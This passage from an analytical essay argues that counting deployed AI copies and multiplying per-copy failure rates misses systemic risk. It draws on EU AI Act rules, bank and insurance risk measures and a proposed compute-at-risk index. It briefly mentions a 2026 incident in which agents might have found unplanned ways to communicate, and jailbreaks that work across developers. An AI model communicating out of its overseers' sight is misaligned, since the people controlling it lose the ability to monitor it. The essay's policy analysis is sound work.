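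If a payment failure would also cost the banks' customers $2 billion, the expected loss from that one copy is about $2 million a year. The score is low because h includes only the cost of the repair. To include the wider losses in h, an assessor would need a list of the people and systems that depend on the copy and an estimate of how long each could manage without it.

### A million small shifts

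Suppose a million copies each advise one voter, and each changes its voter's chance of supporting one party by half a percentage point. If all the copies push voters toward that party, it gains an average of 5,000 votes. If each copy pushes in a random direction, the shifts nearly cancel out, and the typical net change is about 5 votes.

If the assessor does not class such a small shift as a failure, the score is zero in both cases. If the assessor counts every shift as the same small harm, the score is still the same for 5 votes as for 5,000. To differ between the cases, the score would have to include the direction of the shifts and how far they agree, which an assessor can learn only by comparing many conversations.

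Skills can also decline without anyone noticing. If pharmacists catch 99% of a checker's dangerous mistakes, 1% reach patients. If years of relying on the checker reduce the catch rate to 90%, ten times as many mistakes reach patients, even though N and the checker's failure rate haven't changed. Regular tests of pharmacists working without the checker would reveal the decline. Grey and Segerie call the general problem enfeeblement and point out that such systemic risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

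### When withdrawal does the damage

Suppose a hundred thousand clinics rely on an AI service to schedule staff and order supplies. The copies almost never fail, so the score is close to zero. Then the AI provider goes bankrupt and switches off every copy. The number of deployed copies, N, falls to zero, so the score is at its lowest possible value when the damage begins.

Suppose that each of the 100,000 clinics can cope without its copy for 5 days, needs 30 days to find a replacement, and loses $2,000 a day for the remaining 25 days. The total loss is 100,000 × 25 × $2,000, or $5 billion. Tests on individual clinics would not reveal this loss if a clinic that lost its copy on an ordinary day could switch to another supplier within 5 days and lose nothing. The switch takes 30 days only because all the clinics are looking for a replacement at once.

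The inputs that would fix the score are how long users need to replace the service when everyone is trying to, and how long they can manage without it. These also matter for safety planning, because shutting down every copy is one of the main ways to stop a spreading failure, and an operator may hesitate to do so if the shutdown would cost $5 billion.

### The argument from relations between parts

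These cases suggest a general argument against using such a score for systemic harm:

1. Systemic harm depends on relations between the parts of a system, such as what they share, which parts depend on which, and how failures spread.
2. The score contains only the number of copies and the properties of a single copy.
3. Two deployments can have the same number of copies with the same properties, but different relations between them.
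4. Two deployments can therefore have the same score and different systemic risks.

The pharmacies show that such deployments are possible. The claim that systemic harm depends on relations has wide support in finance. Hacker and colleagues note that decades of research in that field have focused on how components interact rather than on their individual properties.

However, some harms that people call systemic can be estimated by counting. Hacker and colleagues, for example, classify the climate damage from AI's energy use as systemic. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whichever copy caused it, so multiplying the number of uses by the emissions per use gives a reasonable estimate of AI's contribution.

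Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this counterexample by classifying energy and water use as direct impacts and reserving "systemic" for harm that arises primarily from AI's integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure. One of their examples is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper. If AI made oil cheaper to extract, for instance, burning the extra oil could matter far more than the electricity the AI used, but no count of copies would include the extra oil.

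Another objection to the argument is that an assessor can include all the consequences of a failure in h, the harm per failure, as in the repaired score for the payment system. But h then depends on the banks and their customers as well as the copy, so tests of the copy can't measure it, and it changes whenever another bank connects.

Even an h that includes every consequence of a single failure does not solve the problem of simultaneous failures. Let P(k) be the probability that exactly k copies fail on the same day, and H(k) the total harm if they do. The expected harm per day is:

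Σ P(k) · H(k)

Expected harm equals N × p × h only if H(k) = h × k, meaning that a hundred simultaneous failures do exactly a hundred times as much harm as one. If harm rises faster than the number of failures, expected harm depends on the whole distribution P(k), but N and p give only its average. If it also matters which copies fail, the assessor needs a harm value for every possible combination of failed copies, and 17 copies already have 131,072 combinations.

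The argument therefore shows that when a score uses only test results and a count of copies, two deployments can have the same score but different risks. The score could still be useful, because an imperfect indicator can be right more often than chance.

### Size as a warning sign

A defender of counting can accept the whole argument and still reply that regulators need a starting point. More people usually depend on a large deployment, and it usually has more connections and more exposure to a single fault. A developer can generally look up how many customers it has, whereas the information needed to map dependencies is scattered among thousands of companies that may not want to share it.

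Maps can also miss unplanned connections, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The number of agents in that test was at least a reason to ask what would happen if they found a way to communicate.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, uses a count in roughly this way. According to Hacker and colleagues, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks. The assessment covers what the count can't measure, such as how the recommendation system spreads illegal content or affects elections. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does.

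I find this reply convincing for deciding whom to investigate first, but much less so for deciding who is safe.

A trigger based only on the number of copies would miss the single copy that schedules the banks' payments, a mistake that could cost billions. It would also require an unnecessary assessment of a million isolated spelling checkers, which takes some staff time. A count therefore needs a second trigger for any system that performs a critical function, however few copies are deployed.

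### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this risk by three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
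- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

The definition therefore includes reach. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systemic risks increase with capabilities and reach.

The AI Act's main test for classifying a model is based on training computation, not on how widely the model is used. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the current text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. A developer can conveniently calculate this figure before release, but it is the same for one copy as for a billion. Hacker and colleagues warn that the threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. The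 Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover some of these uses.

The number of users is a criterion under a second route, which allows the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists the number of business and end users alongside autonomy, scalability and access to tools. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

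This figure counts customers, not copies or dependence. A model that 10,000 bakeries use to write menus would reach it, but one that runs payments for 20 banks would not. The Commission must make an overall assessment, so reaching the figure does not settle the classification. The AI Act Service Desk also explains that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models behind AI agents, so the Commission could take the banks' model seriously despite its few customers.

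The requirement that a risk be "specific" to advanced capabilities may exclude some harms that are serious only because of scale. Hacker and colleagues conclude, reluctantly, that a risk probably qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. A fault equally common in old and new models would not qualify, however many copies had it.

Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found false statement rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If use grew by more than 38% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the total number of false statements would rise despite the lower rate. Both models are now old, but the arithmetic still applies. Hacker and colleagues suggest that more convincing falsehoods might still make the overall risk greater in advanced models, but they consider this a narrow route to recognition under the Act.

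### The Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers more detailed guidance on these duties. According to Hacker and colleagues, its appendices treat the ability to spread at scale as an essential attribute of a systemic risk. Dependence on reach is one of six contributing characteristics. The others are dependence on capabilities, speed, compounding effects, difficulty of reversal and asymmetric impact. Compounding effects and difficulty of reversal are closer to the concerns in the four test cases than a count of users is.

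The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers part of the case of a million copies shifting opinion. Loss of skill and the withdrawal of an essential service are not listed, but developers must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this process will give enough attention to harms outside the four.

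*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but left the definition of systemic risk, the compute presumption and Annex XIII unchanged. It put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, which may help with risks that arise between a model and a platform. The regulation also states that codes of practice do not give developers a presumption of conformity with the Act, contrary to what Hacker and colleagues write, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

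One provision deals directly with the number of copies, but it covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. If a supplier lawfully places one unit on the market before the relevant date, that unit and later units of the same type and model are exempt from the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For other customers, a supplier could sell one copy before the deadline and a million of the same design afterwards without triggering the new duties.

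## Measures built for whole systems in finance and insurance

Bank regulators used to concentrate on whether each bank could survive its own losses, which overlooked how one bank's losses can affect the others. If a bank sells assets quickly to raise cash, it protects itself but lowers the market price. Other banks with the same assets then lose money and may have to sell too. *The G-SIB framework* (2018), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the failure or near-failure of several large banks in the crisis that began in 2007 harmed the whole economy. Regulators responded by adding measures of how important each bank is to the financial system. Some of these could help with AI, where a score for one copy also leaves out its effect on everything else.

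### Value at risk and CoVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank will not exceed with a stated probability. A bank with a weekly 99% VaR of $2.3 billion loses more than that in only one week in a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, extend the idea to the financial system. CoVaR is the system's VaR when one institution is in a particular state, such as distress. Their main measure compares two states:

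ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the institution is in distress − system's VaR when it has a median result

"Distress" here means a loss equal to the institution's own VaR. Defining it as a fixed loss, such as $1 billion, could make a cautious bank look more dangerous to the system than a reckless one, because a loss of that size would be a more extreme event for the cautious bank.

Suppose that weekly losses follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $1 billion at each of two banks and $10 billion for the whole system. Bank A's losses have a correlation of 0.1 with the system's, and bank B's have a correlation of 0.6. In this simple case, ΔCoVaR is the correlation times the system's standard deviation times 2.33, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99%:

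| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own VaR | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| System's VaR, bank at its median | $23 billion | $19 billion |
| System's VaR, bank in distress | $25 billion | $33 billion |
| ΔCoVaR | $2 billion | $14 billion |

A regulator who looked only at each bank's own VaR would treat A and B alike.

Small institutions can also be dangerous together, which Adrian and Brunnermeier call being "systemic as a herd". If bank B split into 100 small banks that always gained and lost together, each would have a hundredth of B's VaR. But distress at one would mean distress at all, so each would still have a ΔCoVaR of $14 billion. A similar measure for one copy of an AI model would reflect the other copies that tend to fail with it, so adding the values for all the copies would count the same damage many times.

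ΔCoVaR is high if a bank's distress spreads to others, but also if the same shock hits them all, so it does not show causation. For AI, it would not distinguish copies that make one another fail from copies that fail from a common cause, and the two problems need different remedies.

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from the weekly share returns of listed US financial companies between 1971 and 2013. Companies that were larger, or that had more debt, higher valuations or more short-term funding for long-term assets, tended to have higher ΔCoVaR later. A forecast using only data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR observed during the crisis of 2007–09. This is encouraging, but the forecast was for ΔCoVaR itself, not for bank failures or economic damage. Adrian and Brunnermeier also published the first version of their paper in September 2008,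 when the crisis was well under way.

Adrian and Brunnermeier's forecasts of future risk tended to be high when current ΔCoVaR was low, because institutions take more risk when markets are calm. Something similar could happen with AI if companies give up their backup systems after a few years without a major outage. A low incident rate would then be a poor guide to systemic risk.

### Five indicators for large banks

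International regulators chose a simpler method for deciding which banks need extra capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) explains that models for estimating a bank's contribution to systemic risk were at a very early stage and might not be robust. The Committee instead gives equal weight to five categories. For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a 3% share scores 300. The Committee illustrates the method with a hypothetical bank:

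| Category | What the indicators measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries | 62.5 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial institutions; securities outstanding | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, and underwriting | 836.6, reduced to 500 |
| Complexity | Certain derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 391.6 |

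The average is 282.5, which rounds to 283. Any bank above 130 counts as globally systemically important, and this bank would need extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk).

Size contributes less than a fifth of the score. The bank has only 2.5% of the sample's exposures but looks after 20% of the assets that the sample's banks hold for clients, who would struggle to find a replacement. A similar category for AI would identify the single copy that schedules a country's bank payments. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because the category affected dominant providers' overall scores more than intended. Without the cap, the bank would score 350. An AI regulator should be wary of copying this cap, because an irreplaceable service may be the main danger.

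The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. Measuring damage separately from likelihood is useful for AI too, because a regulator may be able to estimate how many hospitals depend on a model long before anyone can estimate the model's chance of failing.

Because the indicators are shares, the scores stay the same if every bank doubles in size. The sample's total exposures grew from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to BIS (2025). A bank that grew by the same 69% would have kept its size score, though its failure could do more damage.

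The United States also uses a method with fixed coefficients, under which a bank's score can rise even if its market share does not. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed reducing these coefficients once and then adjusting them every year for growth in nominal GDP. Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, which gives the banking industry's view, calculates that the average extra capital requirement for the largest US banks would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. Under the Basel Committee's relative method it would be 1.4%. Adjusting for GDP is a compromise between the two methods, because a bank's score rises if it grows faster than the economy, even if all its competitors grow just as fast.

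### Effective Compute-at-Risk

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank regulation to AI. It covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Mehta chose this scope because the most capable versions often run inside a company first, few rules apply to them there, and regulators already have some control over external releases. The July 2026 incident supports this choice, since most of the agents involved ran an internal OpenAI model.

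Mehta's measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A is autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is an internal research agent with about 400 users and 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. The central estimate is:

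3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The regulator would use the upper ends of the ranges, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. This is above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls, although the central estimate is below it. A developer that discloses less gets wider ranges and therefore stricter treatment. The agent also falls short on measures of independent testing and the stability of its safe behaviour. The developer would have to suspend the agent's access to the pipeline and stop adding users until an independent audit.

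ECAR improves on a count of users because it can give more weight to one connection than to 400 people. But the number of copies can affect ECAR only through reach, and reach is relative, so no model's score changes if every developer doubles its deployments.

The problem becomes worse when a regulator adds the scores together. Suppose two models each have a training computation of 10²⁶ and an autonomy of 1, and that reach depends only on the number of users:

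| | Users of larger model | Users of smaller model | Reach of each | Total ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 million | 50 million | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Both double | 200 million | 100 million | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Only the larger doubles | 200 million | 50 million | 1 and 0.25 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |

In the last row, the total falls by a sixth even though the number of users has risen from 150 million to 250 million.

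Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index that tracks growth in total ECAR across the most important developers. If the index rose quickly, the regulator would consider tightening controls on all of them. The index also includes dangerous-capability tests and the rate of improvement on benchmarks, but neither measures deployment. A surge in the number of copies could therefore leave the index flat, or even lower it.

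Mehta defends the relative scale because it gives the range from 0 to 1 a natural meaning and adjusts automatically as the industry changes. Mehta also argues that developers find it harder to plan releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one. These are good reasons to use relative reach to decide which developers need the strictest controls, but much weaker reasons to use it in an index meant to detect growth across the industry. To detect that growth, a regulator could divide each model's reach by the largest reach in a fixed year and allow values above 1. The American experience with fixed coefficients suggests that the regulator would then have to defend or revise the thresholds as the industry grew.

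The proposal also covers connections between developers that ECAR leaves out. A central body would look for shared model architectures, training data, cloud providers, software tools and staff. It would raise an alert if, for instance, the same type of jailbreak worked on two developers' systems within a set period. These checks come closer to measuring the relations that cause systemic harm than any multiplication of scores does. Mehta acknowledges that the necessary measurements do not exist yet, and that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting to produce comparable ones.

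### Accumulation in insurance

An insurer can cover 10,000 unrelated house fires a year more easily than one fire that burns down 10,000 houses. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of policies on which a single event could trigger claims. Accumulation is a growing concern with AI because thousands of unrelated companies use the same few models.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with roughly a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. In one case, the losses are independent. In the other, about half of each customer's risk comes from a failure of a model that they all use, which happens once in 200 years:

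| | Independent losses | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | About $100 million | About $100 million |
| 99% VaR | About $124 million | About $69 million |
| Average claims in the worst 1% of years | About $128 million | About $5 billion |
| Claims if the shared model fails | — | $10 billion |

VaR makes the shared case look safer because the shared failure occurs in fewer than one year in a hundred and so lies beyond the cutoff. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, shows the danger. CoVaR can miss rare failures in the same way, and Adrian and Brunnermeier describe a version that uses expected shortfall in place of VaR. Either measure would help only if the insurer already knew that such a failure was possible.

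Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports on a November 2025 *Financial Times* interview with Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. Kalinich said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further upstream. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the US policy institute CSIS, quotes the same interview as referring to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Whether the industry could absorb that many losses also depends on the size of each one. A thousand losses of $400,000 would total $400 million, the same as the single loss, while a thousand of $400 million would total $400 billion.

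*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how the insurance market handles such risks by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Public materials stated a position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and 53% of those positions were explicit offers of cover. That share is an upper limit because the study relied mainly on marketing and public filings rather than signed contracts.

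None of the products publicly offered coverage for losses that accumulate across many policyholders when a widely used model fails. Leung and colleagues explain that such a failure breaks the usual assumption that losses are independent. The possible loss also has no clear limit, and customers would probably not pay a premium high enough to cover it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb, a large insurer, covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could have widespread effects.

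Leung and colleagues compare six possible responses. Model providers could promise to cover some of their customers' losses, and customers could arrange backup models from other providers. Groups of customers could insure one another, and insurers could share the largest losses in a reinsurance pool. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a specified event. The bonds would need an agreed trigger, such as the length of an outage, which may not correspond closely to the losses. A government could also cover losses above some limit, as CSIS notes governments have done for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Backup models are the only option that directly reduces dependence on one provider, whereas the others mainly determine who pays after a failure.

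### The risk added by one more provider

Each additional provider can serve as a backup, but it is also another possible source of failure. Suppose two providers each have an independent 1% chance per year of a complete outage. The chance of at least one outage is 1.99%, almost double that for a single provider, but the chance of both failing in the same year is only 0.01%. The second provider makes the system safer if customers can switch quickly, but not if an outage at either provider causes irreversible damage.

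Developers make a related comparison when they set their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar adjustment if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remained stronger than the competitor's. The paper covers policies up to October 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

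This reasoning is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already use a dangerous model, a second one may add little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know about the first model or may find it hard to switch. They may also achieve more by using two models together.

The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second one like it exposes more people and causes more harm. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, where adding the second model could double the total risk.

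Extending their example to ten independent models shows how a comparison with existing risk can mislead. The second model raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.99%, a 99% increase. The tenth raises it from 8.6% to 9.6%, an increase of only 11%, although it adds nearly as many percentage points. If developers judge their contribution as a proportion of the existing risk, the test becomes easier to pass as that risk rises. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the standard for the rest. A limit on the total risk from all providers would avoid the misleading comparison, but someone outside the companies would have to estimate that total.

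### Concentration, dependency maps and stress tests

A concentration index shows how far a market depends on a few providers. The common Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds the squares of their market shares. If three AI providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's clinics, the index is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

An index of 0.38 means the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 providers of equal size (1/0.38). The index is also the chance that two clinics picked at random have the same provider. If the failures of copies from the same provider have a correlation of 0.1, and failures of copies from different providers are independent, the average correlation is therefore about 0.1 × 0.38, or 0.038. Any number of copies would then be equivalent to at most about 26 independent ones (1/0.038).

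The index depends on which layer the assessor measures. If the two smaller providers use the same cloud company and the largest uses another, the index for cloud services is 0.5. If all three use one cloud company, it is 1. The index also stays the same if every provider doubles its customers, because it measures only relative shares. A regulator should publish it for each layer, together with the number of deployed copies.

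A dependency map would supply the missing detail by recording, for each critical service, the model and cloud provider it uses, the available substitutes, and how long it could manage without AI. The Basel Committee collects its indicators only from a sample based on the 75 largest banks. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the largest providers and the operators of hospitals, payment systems and power grids. It would need a separate rule for small suppliers, because a little-known software tool may be part of many large systems.

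Stress tests use such a map to estimate what would happen in a specified crisis. Suppose the three providers serve 100,000 clinics and the largest, which serves 50,000, goes offline for ten days. All of its clinics have contracts with a backup provider, but the other two providers have spare capacity for only 10,000. The remaining 40,000 clinics have no service and each lose $2,000 a day, for a total of $800 million over the ten days. Checking each clinic's contract separately would not reveal this shortage, because every clinic has a backup contract.

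A stress test can be useful even if nobody knows how likely the crisis is, because it shows where more capacity or a manual procedure would help. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The figure is not a forecast, and it would be more useful to a regulator with a breakdown of which services fail and how quickly they recover.

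### Missing data and gaming

One objection is that AI lacks the data that made these methods possible. Adrian and Brunnermeier had more than 40 years of share prices, which respond when investors become worried about a bank. Mehta accepts that no market continuously reprices the risk from an AI developer. A listed developer's share price reflects the company's expected profits and losses, and may hardly respond to harm to other people.

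The objection is serious for CoVaR. A regulator could still estimate something similar for ordinary outages, for example by comparing how many payments fail on an AI provider's worst days and on typical days. This would reveal some hidden dependence, but not for kinds of failure that have never happened. The objection matters much less for the Basel Committee's indicators, concentration indices and dependency maps, which use reported quantities rather than prices.

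Loss histories are also short. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the AI insurance products they studied, and two of the main specialist insurers had been selling cover for less than two years. Incident reports only partly make up for this. The researchers describe a companion study of 3,054 public incidents that found no losses from model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy as conditions change. Seven products explicitly covered drift, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Whether a risk is insured is therefore weak evidence of how common it is. For rare failures that affect every customer at once, insurers will probably have to rely on stress tests for some time.

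Companies may also improve their score on a published measure without reducing the risk. Mehta describes how banks chose favourable assumptions in their own models to lower their risk-weighted assets, and so the capital they needed. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own calculation cannot fall below 72.5% of the result from a standard method. For ECAR, Mehta proposes standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's rating and the standard one, and independent audits.

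The timing of reports can also distort scores. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the Federal Reserve's proposal would average some indicators over time to reduce temporary distortions. An AI regulator should average the number of copies in the same way, since a provider can switch off a hundred thousand of them for the day of a count much more easily than a bank can sell a business. The regulator should also group models that share weights, or a provider could make the market look less concentrated by selling one model under several names.

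Gaming is a reason to use several measures and check them against one another, though adding measures does not make uncertain inputs accurate. Mehta acknowledges that ECAR and its companion measures could give false assurance by making rough estimates look rigorous, and proposes testing them in pilot exercises first. Mehta also wants the regulator to respond to the Capability Surge Index with a public, reasoned decision, rather than let the index set the controls automatically. That seems right while the inputs are so uncertain, especially when the index falls and developers ask for looser controls.
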